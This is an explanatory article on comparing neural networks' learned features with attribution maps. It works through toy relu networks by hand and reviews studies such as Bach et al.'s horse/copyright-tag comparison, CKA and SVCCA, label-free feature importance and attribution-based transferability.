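# Comparing the learned features of two neural networks with attribution maps

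## What attribution maps show and why they are used to compare networks

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score for how much it matters to a number that a neural network computes. For a network that labels photographs, the parts are usually pixels and the number is usually the network's score for a label such as "horse". Researchers can compare two networks' maps for the same photographs to see whether their label scores depend on the same pixels. Two networks may label horses equally well even though one network's score depends on the animal and the other's on a line of text in the corner of the picture.

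### Networks, units and features

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer takes the input, and each later layer takes the previous layer's output. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) write a network with $L$ layers as $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$. A unit, or neuron, is the part of a layer that computes a single number, its activation. Most units multiply each incoming number by a weight, add up the products and pass the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples.

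Raghu (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA*, describes a unit by its activations over a set of inputs, so fifty images give a list of fifty numbers. The lists for all the units in a layer form a table with one row per input and one column per unit. This table is the layer's representation of those inputs.

The word "feature" has two meanings in this field. An input feature is one element of the input that receives a score, such as a pixel, an image patch, a word or a table column. A learned feature is a pattern the network has learned to respond to, such as an edge, a wheel or the texture of wool. A learned feature may be carried by a single unit, a group of units or a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of units. Attribution maps score input features, but people who compare networks often want to know about learned features, and much of the difficulty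 is in inferring learned features from the scores.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give the usual formal definition of attribution in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. For an input $x = [x_1, \dots, x_N]$ and one output of the network, $S_c(x)$, an attribution method assigns each $x_i$ a contribution $R_i^c$ to that output. The contributions, arranged in the shape of the input, form the attribution map. Researchers usually display it as a heatmap, with red for input features that raise the output and blue for those that lower it. The explained quantity, which is the number the map accounts for, can also be the activation of a unit inside the network or a summary of a whole layer.

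Most attribution methods belong to one of three families. Gradient methods measure how fast the explained quantity changes when each input feature changes slightly. Occlusion methods replace input features with a neutral value and record how much the explained quantity changes. Path methods gradually change the whole input from a reference input, called the baseline, to the actual input and add up each feature's effect along the way. Ancona and colleagues proved that five well-known methods give identical scores on a linear model when the reference value is zero. On nonlinear networks the methods can disagree, so anyone comparing two networks has to apply the same method to both to avoid mistaking differences between methods for differences between networks.

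### A pair of networks small enough to work by hand

Two networks with two inputs and two hidden units each are enough to show most of what can happen in a comparison:

$$A(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1) + \mathrm{relu}(x_2)$$

$$B(x) = 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1) - 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$$

For non-negative inputs, network A adds the two numbers. Network B returns three times the smaller one, $B(x) = 3\min(x_1, x_2)$. If $x_1$ is larger, B's expression reduces to $3x_1 - 3(x_1 - x_2) = 3x_2$. Otherwise the second term is zero, which leaves $3x_1$.

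| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Hidden units of A | Output of A | Hidden units of B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| (4, 2) | (4, 2) | 6 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 4 | (2, 0) | 6 |

At $x = (2, 1)$, both networks output 3 and have hidden activations (2, 1). Their outputs and hidden activations also match for every non-negative input with $x_2 = x_1/2$, so a test set made only of such inputs would not reveal that the networks differ. But if $x_1$ rises from 2 to 2.1 while $x_2$ stays at 1, the output of A rises to 3.1 and the output of B stays at 3.

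### Equal accuracy, different evidence

Accuracy measures how often a network is correct, not how it reaches its answers. Training data usually contain several cues that correlate with the right label, and training favours whichever cues lower the error, whether or not a person would accept them as reasons. As a result, different models can fit the same data equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) recounts that he had already linked the effect to attribution, since equally good models gave the input features different scores.

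*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the form of the effect that matters most for comparing maps "decision-basis multiplicity". It occurs when models of comparable performance assign the same class to the same input but associate that prediction with different input features. The paper measures it by comparing attribution profiles only across pairs of models that agree on the class, so that differences in the predicted class are not confused with differences in the features associated with it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a large set of equally good models, and that another training run could have produced a different member.

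*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) is an early and unusually clear example. Later work often cites it as Lapuschkin and colleagues (2016), using the first author's later surname. The paper compares a deep network with a Fisher-vector classifier, an older kind of system that describes many small patches of an image, condenses the descriptions into one long vector and applies a linear classifier to it. Both had to recognise 20 kinds of object in Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. The paper uses maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method related to the gradient methods. It passes the output score backwards through the layers, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution.

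The Fisher-vector classifier and the deep network recognized horses almost equally well, with average precisions of 80.45% and 81.60%. Average precision measures how reliably a system ranks images that contain the object above images that do not. In one photograph, the deep network's map covered the horse, while the Fisher-vector map put nearly all its weight on the bottom-left corner, where there was a copyright tag. Removing the tag changed the Fisher-vector map completely but hardly changed the deep network's map. The average of many maps for the class showed the same bright corner, so the pattern was not limited to this photograph.

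The result for boats was similar but milder. The scores were 70.88% and 77.20%, and the Fisher-vector map mainly highlighted the water below the boat. Bach and colleagues inferred that this classifier would do badly on boats out of the water, a weakness that would not show up in a test set full of boats at sea. They also measured the use of context by dividing the average relevance per pixel outside the annotated box around the object by the average inside it. This ratio was generally higher for the Fisher-vector classifier, though the gap varied considerably between classes.

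The horse example makes the comparison look cleaner than it is. The Fisher-vector classifier received higher-resolution images than the deep network and was trained on the 2007 edition of the collection, whereas the deep network was ready-made and fine-tuned on the 2012 edition. Some of the difference in the evidence they used may therefore come from these differences in data. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), which repeats the comparison, notes that the Fisher-vector maps are also coarser because the method spreads each patch's relevance evenly over all its pixels. The difference in sharpness between the maps is therefore partly due to how relevance is assigned to pixels. These differences don't explain away the copyright tag result, which was tested directly by removing the tag.

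The horse example also shows why maps suit comparisons between very different systems. A Fisher-vector classifier has no layers that correspond to those of a deep network, and their units cannot be paired. But both systems take the same photographs as input, so their maps cover the same pixels.

### What similarity scores for representations leave out

The other approach compares what happens inside the networks. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks with the same architecture on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. For each unit in one network, they then found the unit in the same layer of another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over the validation images. In the first layer, 17% of units had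 no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

A unit may have no match in the other network even if both networks have learned the same features. For example, one network might use six units to cover the range of human faces where the other uses five, leaving the sixth without a match. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each unit from a weighted sum of a few units in the other network. The predictions worked fairly well with an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In deeper layers they failed even with no limit on the number of units, and Li and colleagues could not explain why. The 92% figure may therefore overstate how much the networks differ, but the experiment does not show by how much.

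Later methods compared whole layers instead of matching individual units. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which first reduces each representation to the directions that account for most of its variance, usually 99%. It then finds a weighted sum of directions from each network so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It repeats this for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. In a demonstration on two networks for small colour images, the most active units had no clear correspondence, but the combinations that SVCCA aligned were nearly identical.

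Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment, or CKA, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). In its linear form, CKA starts by subtracting from each unit's activations their mean. It then takes the dot product between the rows for every pair of inputs, which yields a table $K$ of how alike the first network's responses to those inputs are. With $L$ as the same table for the second network, the score is

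$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{tr}(LL)}}$$

CKA runs from 0 to 1. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports the main argument for using it, which is that CKA identified corresponding layers in networks that had started from different random weights, while SVCCA and related methods did not.

Both scores are designed to ignore some differences. The order of units in a layer is arbitrary, for instance, and shuffling them changes neither score. Researchers disagree about what else SVCCA ignores. Raghu and colleagues claim that it is unaffected by any affine transformation, meaning any invertible linear mixing of the units plus a shift. Klabunde and colleagues say it is unaffected only by rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts. The narrower list looks right for the method as described, because stretching one direction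 more than another can change which directions the first step keeps.

Linear CKA between networks A and B is exactly 1 on the inputs (0, 0), (2, 1) and (4, 2), where their hidden activations coincide, but 0.74 on the inputs (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of inputs. A score of 0.74 also does not show that B has a unit for the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$ where A has a unit for $x_2$. Nor does CKA measure how each network uses its hidden activations. At (2, 1), network A computes 2 + 1 and network B computes 6 − 3 from the same pair of activations.

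*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) makes the same criticism of most existing measures, that they quantify how similar two representations are without explaining what makes them similar. Klabunde and colleagues add that a score between the extremes rarely has an intuitive meaning and that changing the representation of a single input can shift CKA strongly. The scores are still useful for tasks such as finding which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, but these limitations are reasons to use them alongside other methods.

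### Three claims that a comparison might support

An attribution map gives direct evidence only about which input features affect the quantity being explained. Readers comparing two networks' maps can easily confuse the claim that the networks depend on the same parts of the input with the claims that they respond to the same patterns or compute in the same way.

An attribution map gives each pixel a score but does not describe the pattern in those pixels. Two networks' maps could therefore match on the flank of a sheep even if one network responds to the texture of the wool and the other to its colour. Bach and colleagues inferred from their sheep maps that the Fisher-vector classifier used wool texture and the deep network used the animal's outline, because relevance fell on the fleece in one map and along the contour in the other, and because wool is hard to make out at low resolution.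 This is plausible, but a proper test would alter the texture and keep the outline. Networks with different maps may still have learned the same patterns. For example, both may have learned to detect wheels, while only one uses them in its score for "bicycle".

Attribution maps are even weaker evidence about how a network computes its output. Klabunde and colleagues class the comparison of gradient maps as a measure of functional similarity, which concerns output behaviour, separate from measures that compare internal activations. A variant of network B shows why this is sensible. For non-negative inputs, the variant $3\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2) - 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$ equals $3\min(x_1, x_2)$, as B does, so any method that uses only the outputs on those inputs must give the two networks the same map. At (2, 1), however, the variant's hidden activations are (1, 0), while B's are (2, 1).

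## Choosing what to explain in each network: an output, a unit or a whole layer

An attribution map explains a single number, so comparing maps from two networks makes sense only if the two numbers correspond. Maps for one network's "sheep" score and another's "dog" score would probably differ even if the networks were identical. The same problem is harder to notice with hidden units. If we compare a unit that responds to wool in one network with a unit that responds to grass in the other, the difference between their maps is not evidence about whether the second network has also learned to respond to wool.

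For many attribution methods, choosing between an output, a single unit and a summary of a layer only changes how the hidden units are weighted. Gradient times input, for example, multiplies each input feature by the gradient of the explained quantity with respect to that feature. Differentiation is linear, so the map for a weighted sum of units is the same weighted sum of the units' maps.

The first hidden unit in both networks A and B is $\mathrm{relu}(x_1)$. At $x = (2, 1)$ it rises at rate 1 with $x_1$ and does not depend on $x_2$, so its map is (2, 0). A's second unit, $\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$, has the map (0, 1). B's second unit, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$, has the map (2, −1). Its score for $x_2$ is negative because raising $x_2$ lowers the unit's activation. The remaining maps in the table are weighted sums of these.

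| Explained quantity | Weights on A's units | Map for A | Weights on B's units | Map for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, −3) | (0, 3) |
| First hidden unit | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Second hidden unit | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Mean of the hidden units | (½, ½) | (1, 0.5) | (½, ½) | (2, −0.5) |
| Hidden units weighted by their activations | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (2, 1) | (6, −1) |

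The two maps have the same sum in every row because the networks' outputs and hidden activations match at this input. The maps are identical for the first hidden unit but give $x_2$ opposite signs for the second. Whether A and B appear to rely on the same input features therefore depends on what the maps explain.

### A class score that both networks share

Two classifiers trained on the same labels have outputs that correspond by design, so a class score is the easiest quantity to match. According to *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022), researchers typically explain the score of the correct class if they know it, and otherwise the score of the class to which the network gives the highest probability. Using the top-ranked class is risky in a comparison because the two networks may rank different classes first. Explaining the same class in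 both networks avoids this problem.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also suggest combining the maps for all the classes, weighting each map by the probability that the network assigns to its class. When one class has a probability near 1, the result is almost the same as that class's map. But if two networks assign different probabilities, some of the difference between their combined maps would come from the weights. Using the same weights for both networks would remove that part.

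Explaining an output also requires choosing between its raw score and its probability. Most classifiers convert raw scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the scores. Suppose one network adds the same brightness-dependent amount to all its raw scores. This does not change its probabilities, but its map for the raw "sheep" score includes the effect of brightness. A map for the "sheep" score minus the "dog" score does not, because the added amount cancels.

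Even a well-matched class score describes only the decision, not the representation behind it. The variant of network B described earlier has the same output map as B, but at (2, 1) its hidden units have the maps (0, 1) and (0, 0), while B's have (2, 0) and (2, −1). Both of B's hidden units depend on $x_1$ at this input, but the effects of $x_1$ on the output through the two units cancel. The output map does not show this dependence, and it would also omit any learned feature that the network does not use for that class.

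Two networks may have no output in common. For example, one may label photographs while the other fills in missing parts of them. To compare these networks, researchers have to explain a unit or a layer inside each one.

### A single unit and its counterpart

The order of units in a layer is arbitrary, so position does not show which units in the two networks correspond. If B's hidden units swapped places, comparing the second unit in each network would mean comparing $\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$ with $\mathrm{relu}(x_1)$.

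Matching units by their activations works even when the two networks order their units differently, but Li and colleagues found that many units have no strong match. A strong match can also be misleading. On inputs where $x_2 = x_1/2$, the second units of A and B have the same activation and so correlate perfectly. Their maps at (2, 1) are (0, 1) and (2, −1), which show that A's unit rises with $x_2$ while B's falls. Attribution maps are therefore a useful check on matches based on activations.

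A harder case arises when networks mix the same information differently. Let one layer have activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, and let the corresponding layer of another network have

$$u = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The second pair is the first pair rotated by 45 degrees. The next layer can undo the rotation, so both networks can compute the same output. If A's hidden units are $h_1$ and $h_2$, their maps at (2, 1) are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the rotated units' maps are roughly (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71). No pairing of units would show that the layers hold the same information. One response is to match directions using learned dictionaries. Another is to use conductance, which measures how much of an output's change passes through each hidden unit.

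Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether single-unit maps are easier to interpret when training encourages each unit to have its own meaning. They used two kinds of variational autoencoder, β-VAE and TC-VAE. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses the input into a few numbers called latent units, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from them. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs an average and a spread for each latent unit. Both β-VAE and TC-VAE have a penalty of strength β that pushes the units towards separate factors of variation, such as the position and size of a shape. Units that respond to separate factors are called disentangled.

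They trained networks of both types on handwritten digits from MNIST and simple computer-generated shapes from dSprites, with β set to 1, 5 and 10. They then computed a map for each latent unit and measured the correlation between the maps of different units. A lower correlation would mean that the units depended on more distinct parts of the image. As β rose, this correlation fell slightly on the digits (rank correlation with β of −0.15) and increased on the shapes (0.43).

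For each collection, Crabbé and van der Schaar looked more closely at the network whose units had the least correlated maps. These maps were still hard to interpret. One unit of the shapes network had high scores inside one square but only along the edges of another. Several units could also have similar maps for the same image. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that this is compatible with disentanglement, because both the position and the size of a shape can be read from its edges. Two units can therefore have the same map but carry different information, so similar maps are weak evidence that two units are counterparts.

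Two replications report mixed results for the trend with β. Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, found that the correlation rose with β in every case except TC-VAE on the digits. They ran five networks per setting, whereas the original paper reports 20, and they caution against drawing a specific conclusion because the results varied so widely.

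Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models”*, agreed that a higher β alone does not strongly separate the maps. When they also penalised differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels during training, the correlation between the units' maps on the digits fell clearly as β rose. Training can therefore make unit maps more distinct, but this is little help when comparing networks that already exist, and a distinct map still does not show which factor the unit responds to.

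### A whole layer through label-free feature importance

Explaining a layer as a whole avoids the need to pair units, but a layer's response is a list of numbers and an attribution map can explain only one. Crabbé and van der Schaar turn the list into a single number with an inner product. They write $f(x)$ for the layer's activations at the input of interest, $x$, and define a function of any other input $z$:

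$$g_x(z) = \langle f(x), f(z) \rangle = \sum_j f_j(x)\, f_j(z)$$

The resulting map is called label-free feature importance because it requires neither labels nor classes. The attribution method varies $z$ and gives scores for the point $z = x$. The activations $f(x)$ stay fixed and act as weights, so a unit that is strongly active at $x$ counts for more and an inactive unit contributes nothing. The attribution method must be linear, meaning that the map for a weighted sum of quantities is the weighted sum of their maps.

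For A and B at $x = (2, 1)$, where both layers have activations (2, 1), the functions are

$$g_x^A(z) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(z_1) + \mathrm{relu}(z_2)$$

$$g_x^B(z) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(z_1) + \mathrm{relu}(z_1 - z_2)$$

At $z = (2, 1)$, the first changes at rates (2, 1) and the second at rates (3, −1). Multiplying by the input gives the maps (4, 1) for A and (6, −1) for B. The activations are identical, but the maps differ because they also reflect how the activations would change if the input changed. CKA does not use this information.

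**Completeness.** If an attribution method is complete, its scores add up to the explained quantity at the input minus its value at the baseline $\bar{x}$. Writing $b_i$ for the label-free score of input feature $i$ and applying this to $g_x$ gives

$$\sum_i b_i = g_x(x) - g_x(\bar{x}) = \|f(x)\|^2 - \langle f(x), f(\bar{x}) \rangle$$

The scores divide up the squared length of the layer's response, minus a baseline term. With a baseline of (0, 0), this term is zero for A and B, and both maps sum to $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. Gradient times input is complete here because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every hidden activation by that number, but it is not complete in general. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input, is complete for a much wider range of networks.

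**Rotation.** Rotating or reflecting the layer's activations, or reordering its units, amounts to multiplying them by a matrix $T$ with $T^\top T = I$. The inner product becomes

$$\langle Tf(x), Tf(z) \rangle = f(x)^\top T^\top T f(z) = f(x)^\top f(z)$$

Since $g_x$ is the same function as before, its map is also the same. For example, after the 45-degree rotation of A's hidden layer, the activations at (2, 1) are $3/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$. Weighting the rotated units' maps by these activations gives (3, 1.5) and (1, −0.5), which add up to (4, 1) again.

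Other changes to the layer do alter the map. If an invertible matrix $M$ replaces $T$, the inner product becomes $f(x)^\top M^\top M f(z)$, which is generally a different function. Scaling all units by the same factor $c$ only multiplies the map by $c^2$, so a score that ignores overall size, such as a correlation, stays the same. Scaling units unequally can change the relative importance of input features. Suppose we double the activation of A's second unit and halve its outgoing weight. The network's output does not change, but the label-free map at (2, 1) goes from (4, 1) to (4, 4), so the second input feature goes from a quarter of the first's importance to equal importance.

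Adding a constant to a unit also changes the map, even if the next layer subtracts it. Adding 1 to A's second unit raises that unit's weight in $g_x$ from 1 to 2, and the map becomes (4, 2). Subtracting each unit's average activation over a common set of inputs, as CKA does, would remove this effect. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation would remove the effect of unequal scaling, but the map would then depend on how the layer is rotated.

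These are practical concerns for autoencoders. In the digit encoders that Crabbé and van der Schaar compare, the latent units are not followed by a nonlinear function, and the decoder starts with a linear layer. The decoder could compensate for any invertible mixing, scaling or shifting of the latent units, so two autoencoders could rebuild every image identically and still have different label-free maps.

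Giving inactive units zero weight also has a drawback, because the map then leaves out an input's role in keeping those units off. At the input (1, 2), B's hidden activations are (1, 0), so $g_x(z)$ is $\mathrm{relu}(z_1)$ and $x_2$ receives a score of zero. But lowering $x_2$ to 0 would turn the second unit on, changing the activations to (1, 1).

Crabbé and van der Schaar checked their scores by replacing the highest-scoring input features with baseline values and measuring how far the layer's activations moved. They did this for networks trained on MNIST digits, heartbeat recordings and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. In all three cases, replacing these features moved the activations further than replacing random ones. Both replications confirmed this for the digits and heartbeats. For the photographs, Langezaal and colleagues obtained curves of a different shape, though integrated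 gradients and the related method Gradient SHAP still did better than random choice. Pariza and colleagues could not reproduce the advantage over random pixels on CIFAR-10. They did find it on Tiny ImageNet, another collection of photographs, but not on a network of academic citations.

### Encoders trained on different tasks

The 2022 paper mainly uses label-free importance to compare networks that have no output in common. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained three autoencoders on MNIST. One rebuilt the original image, one removed added noise, and one filled in pixels hidden at random. They also trained a classifier with the same encoder design. In all four networks, the layer they explained had four units.

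They used Gradient SHAP with a black image as the baseline. This method averages gradients at random points between the baseline and the input. They then correlated the scores from each pair of encoders over all pixels and test images, and averaged the results over five runs. Langezaal and colleagues repeated the comparison and added one with integrated gradients.

| Tasks of the two encoders | Crabbé and van der Schaar, Gradient SHAP | Langezaal and colleagues, Gradient SHAP | Langezaal and colleagues, integrated gradients |
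|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding and removing noise | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Rebuilding and filling in | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Removing noise and filling in | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Rebuilding and classifying | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Removing noise and classifying | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Filling in and classifying | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude from the moderate correlations that encoders trained on different tasks do not have interchangeable representations. They also conclude that classification is not a special case for feature importance, because the classifier's maps agree with the autoencoders' maps about as well as the autoencoders' maps agree with one another. Pariza and colleagues found nearly the same correlations, from 0.32 to 0.44.

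The conclusion about classification depends on the attribution method. With Gradient SHAP, the most similar pair is the classifier and the autoencoder that rebuilds the image. With integrated gradients, the three autoencoders are more similar to one another than any of them is to the classifier. This ordering is uncertain too, because the differences are small and the integrated-gradients figures varied more between runs, by up to 0.07. Langezaal and colleagues take the higher average correlation as a sign that integrated gradients is the better method, but agreement between encoders trained for different purposes does not measure accuracy.

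The larger conclusion, that the training task changes the representation, lacks a control because the study does not report the correlation between two encoders trained on the same task from different random starting weights. If that correlation were also about 0.4, the differences in the table could be due to chance in training rather than the task. The background could also raise the correlations. Gradient SHAP multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero in every encoder. If the scores on the digit are mostly positive, these shared zeros raise the correlation even when different parts of the digit matter in each encoder.

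Langezaal and colleagues also tested a stacked capsule autoencoder, an encoder with a very different design that represents an image as a set of parts with positions. Its maps correlated with those of the other four encoders at 0.37 to 0.43 under Gradient SHAP, no lower than the correlations among encoders of the same design. The whole-layer approach can therefore be applied across architectures, but the correlations alone do not separate the effect of architecture from that of the task.

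### Predicting which networks transfer well

An earlier study, *Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2019), used whole-layer maps to predict which trained networks would be good starting points for learning a new task. The Taskonomy project had already ranked such starting points for a set of vision tasks, such as estimating depth and finding edges, by training transfers between the tasks and comparing the results. This takes a lot of computation, since 20 tasks make 380 ordered pairs. Song and colleagues asked whether networks with similar attribution maps also transfer well to each other.

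They collected about 1,000 unlabelled images, which they called probe data, and passed them through each network. For every image they computed a map for each unit in the encoder's output and averaged the maps over the units. They converted the maps to a common size and defined the distance between networks $m_i$ and $m_j$ as

$$d(m_i, m_j) = \frac{N}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \cos(A_k^i, A_k^j)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images and $A_k^i$ is the map of network $m_i$ for image $k$. The cosine is the maps' dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it equals 1 when one map is a positive multiple of the other. The distance is 1 divided by the average cosine. The distance is at least 1 when the average is positive, but a negative average would make it negative and rank the least similar networks as the closest.

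With gradient times input, averaging the units' maps is the same as explaining the layer's mean activation. For A and B at (2, 1), this gives the maps (1, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), which have a cosine similarity of 0.76 and a distance of 1.32. Unlike label-free importance, the averaged map can change when the layer's activations are rotated or reflected. Reversing the sign of A's second unit and of its outgoing weight changes the averaged map to (1, −0.5) but leaves the label-free map at (4, 1).

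Song and colleagues tested the distances on 20 Taskonomy networks, all with the same encoder architecture. For each target task, they counted a source as correct if Taskonomy ranked it among the five best. In the best-performing setup they describe, which applied layer-wise relevance propagation to COCO images, about 85% of the sources ranked among the three nearest to each target were correct. Choosing at random from the 19 possible sources would give about 26%. The whole calculation took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, compared with thousands of hours for Taskonomy.

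Transfer is not symmetric, since a network for task 1 may help with task 2 more than the reverse, but the distance between the two networks is the same in both directions. The mismatch matters less because the method only ranks the sources for each target, and one network can be another's nearest neighbour without the reverse being true.

The distances also agreed with SVCCA, which correlates combinations of units across networks. Over all pairs of networks, the two sets of similarities had a Pearson correlation of 0.939 but a rank correlation of only 0.660. The rank correlation is more relevant to a method that ranks networks, because a few extreme pairs can dominate a Pearson correlation. The two methods don't have to agree on every pair, since A and B have different maps even on inputs where their hidden layers correlate perfectly. SVCCA also predicted transfer well, and the maps did about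 as well or better with two of the three attribution methods that Song and colleagues tried.

The exception was saliency, the absolute value of the gradient. Song and colleagues suggest that gradients alone do not fully capture how relevant an input feature is to the output. Taking absolute values also hides whether an input feature raises or lowers a unit's activation.

Song and colleagues found that the similarities between networks were much the same whether the probe images came from Taskonomy, a separate collection of indoor scenes, or COCO, which covers a wider range of everyday scenes. COCO and the indoor scenes predicted Taskonomy's rankings better than Taskonomy's own images did. Song and colleagues guess that richer textures help to distinguish the networks, but they did not test this. Varying the number of images from 100 to 2,000 had little effect, and they judged a few hundred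 to be enough.

They also applied the method to 18 networks from other sources, with a wider range of architectures. The networks that classify photographs clustered together despite their different designs. So did four networks trained on different image collections to fill in missing parts of images. Song and colleagues take the second result as a sign that the task matters more than the training images, but those four networks also share an architecture, which could explain their similarity. The 18 networks had no measured transfer results to compare with the distances, only similarities from SVCCA. All the networks in the study were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters across the whole image, so the study does not show that the distances would predict transfer between transformers.

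## Comparing networks with gradient-based maps

After matching the explained quantities in two networks, researchers need a method for scoring the input features. Gradient-based methods are among the fastest. They run the network forwards to compute the explained quantity and backwards to compute its derivatives. The number of runs does not grow with the number of input features.

### The plain gradient

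The simplest map takes an input $x$ and an explained quantity $S_c$, such as the score for class $c$, and gives each input feature the derivative of that quantity:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

For photographs, researchers often drop the gradient's sign. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, possibly because the sign depends on context. For example, brightening a ball might raise the "ball" score against a dark background and lower it against a bright one.

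A gradient measures local sensitivity, not total contribution. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a formula for the capital two investments produce in ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar earns far more in the second investment. But if someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second only 10,000.

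At $x = (2, 1)$, the gradient is (1, 1) for network A and (0, 3) for network B. B depends on both inputs, since it returns three times the smaller one. Here that is $x_2$, so a small change in $x_1$ has no effect. If $x_1$ falls below 1, it becomes the smaller input, and B's output drops from 3 to 0 as $x_1$ goes from 1 to 0. At (1, 2), where $x_1$ is smaller, B's gradient is (3, 0).

The same thing happens in larger networks when a score levels off. An important input feature can then have a strong overall effect but a small derivative, which Smilkov and colleagues call saturation. Two networks might both need a wheel in the image to recognise a bicycle, but if one network's score has levelled off, its gradient on the wheel will be close to zero.

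### Gradient times input and relevance propagation

Written out, gradient times input is

$$R_i^c(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the investment example, this gives the correct contributions of 105,000 and 10,000. But B's output map at (2, 1) was (0, 3), so its value for $x_1$ is still zero. The multiplication also introduces new zeros. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black pixels have the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

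Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse maps, has several versions. In the one known as the ε-rule, unit $i$ receives the relevance

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, a_i}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\; r_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the unit's activation, $w_{ji}$ is its weight into unit $j$ of the next layer, and $z_j$ is the total that unit $j$ receives, including any constant. The small number ε prevents division by zero.

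For B at (2, 1), the output is 6 − 3 = 3, so the hidden units receive relevances of 6 and −3. The first unit depends only on $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets all 6. The second unit's total is 2 − 1 = 1, so $x_1$ gets 2/1 × (−3) = −6 and $x_2$ gets −1/1 × (−3) = 3. Adding each input's relevances gives the map (0, 3).

Ancona and colleagues show that layer-wise relevance propagation with the ε-rule gives the same result as gradient times input when relu is the network's only nonlinear function and ε is negligible. Using both methods on two such networks therefore does not provide two independent checks. The methods can diverge with other functions. Sigmoid and softplus are not zero at zero, so the ratio of a unit's output to its input can become very large, and the ε-rule then concentrates relevance on a few input features. If only one of two networks uses such a function, their relevance maps may differ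 for this reason alone.

### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps of photographs are usually speckled. Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivative for a single pixel could fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random noise added:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_k), \qquad g_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

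The result is another map with one score for each input feature. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

The noise level affects the result of a comparison. At (2, 1) with $\sigma = 0.5$, the average gradient over many noisy copies is about (1.00, 0.98) for A and (0.24, 2.76) for B. B now has a positive score for $x_1$ because $x_1$ is the smaller input in about 8% of the copies. With $\sigma = 0.2$ this almost never happens, and B's score for $x_1$ is practically zero again. The noise level should therefore be the same for both networks, and it is worth checking whether the conclusion holds at other levels.

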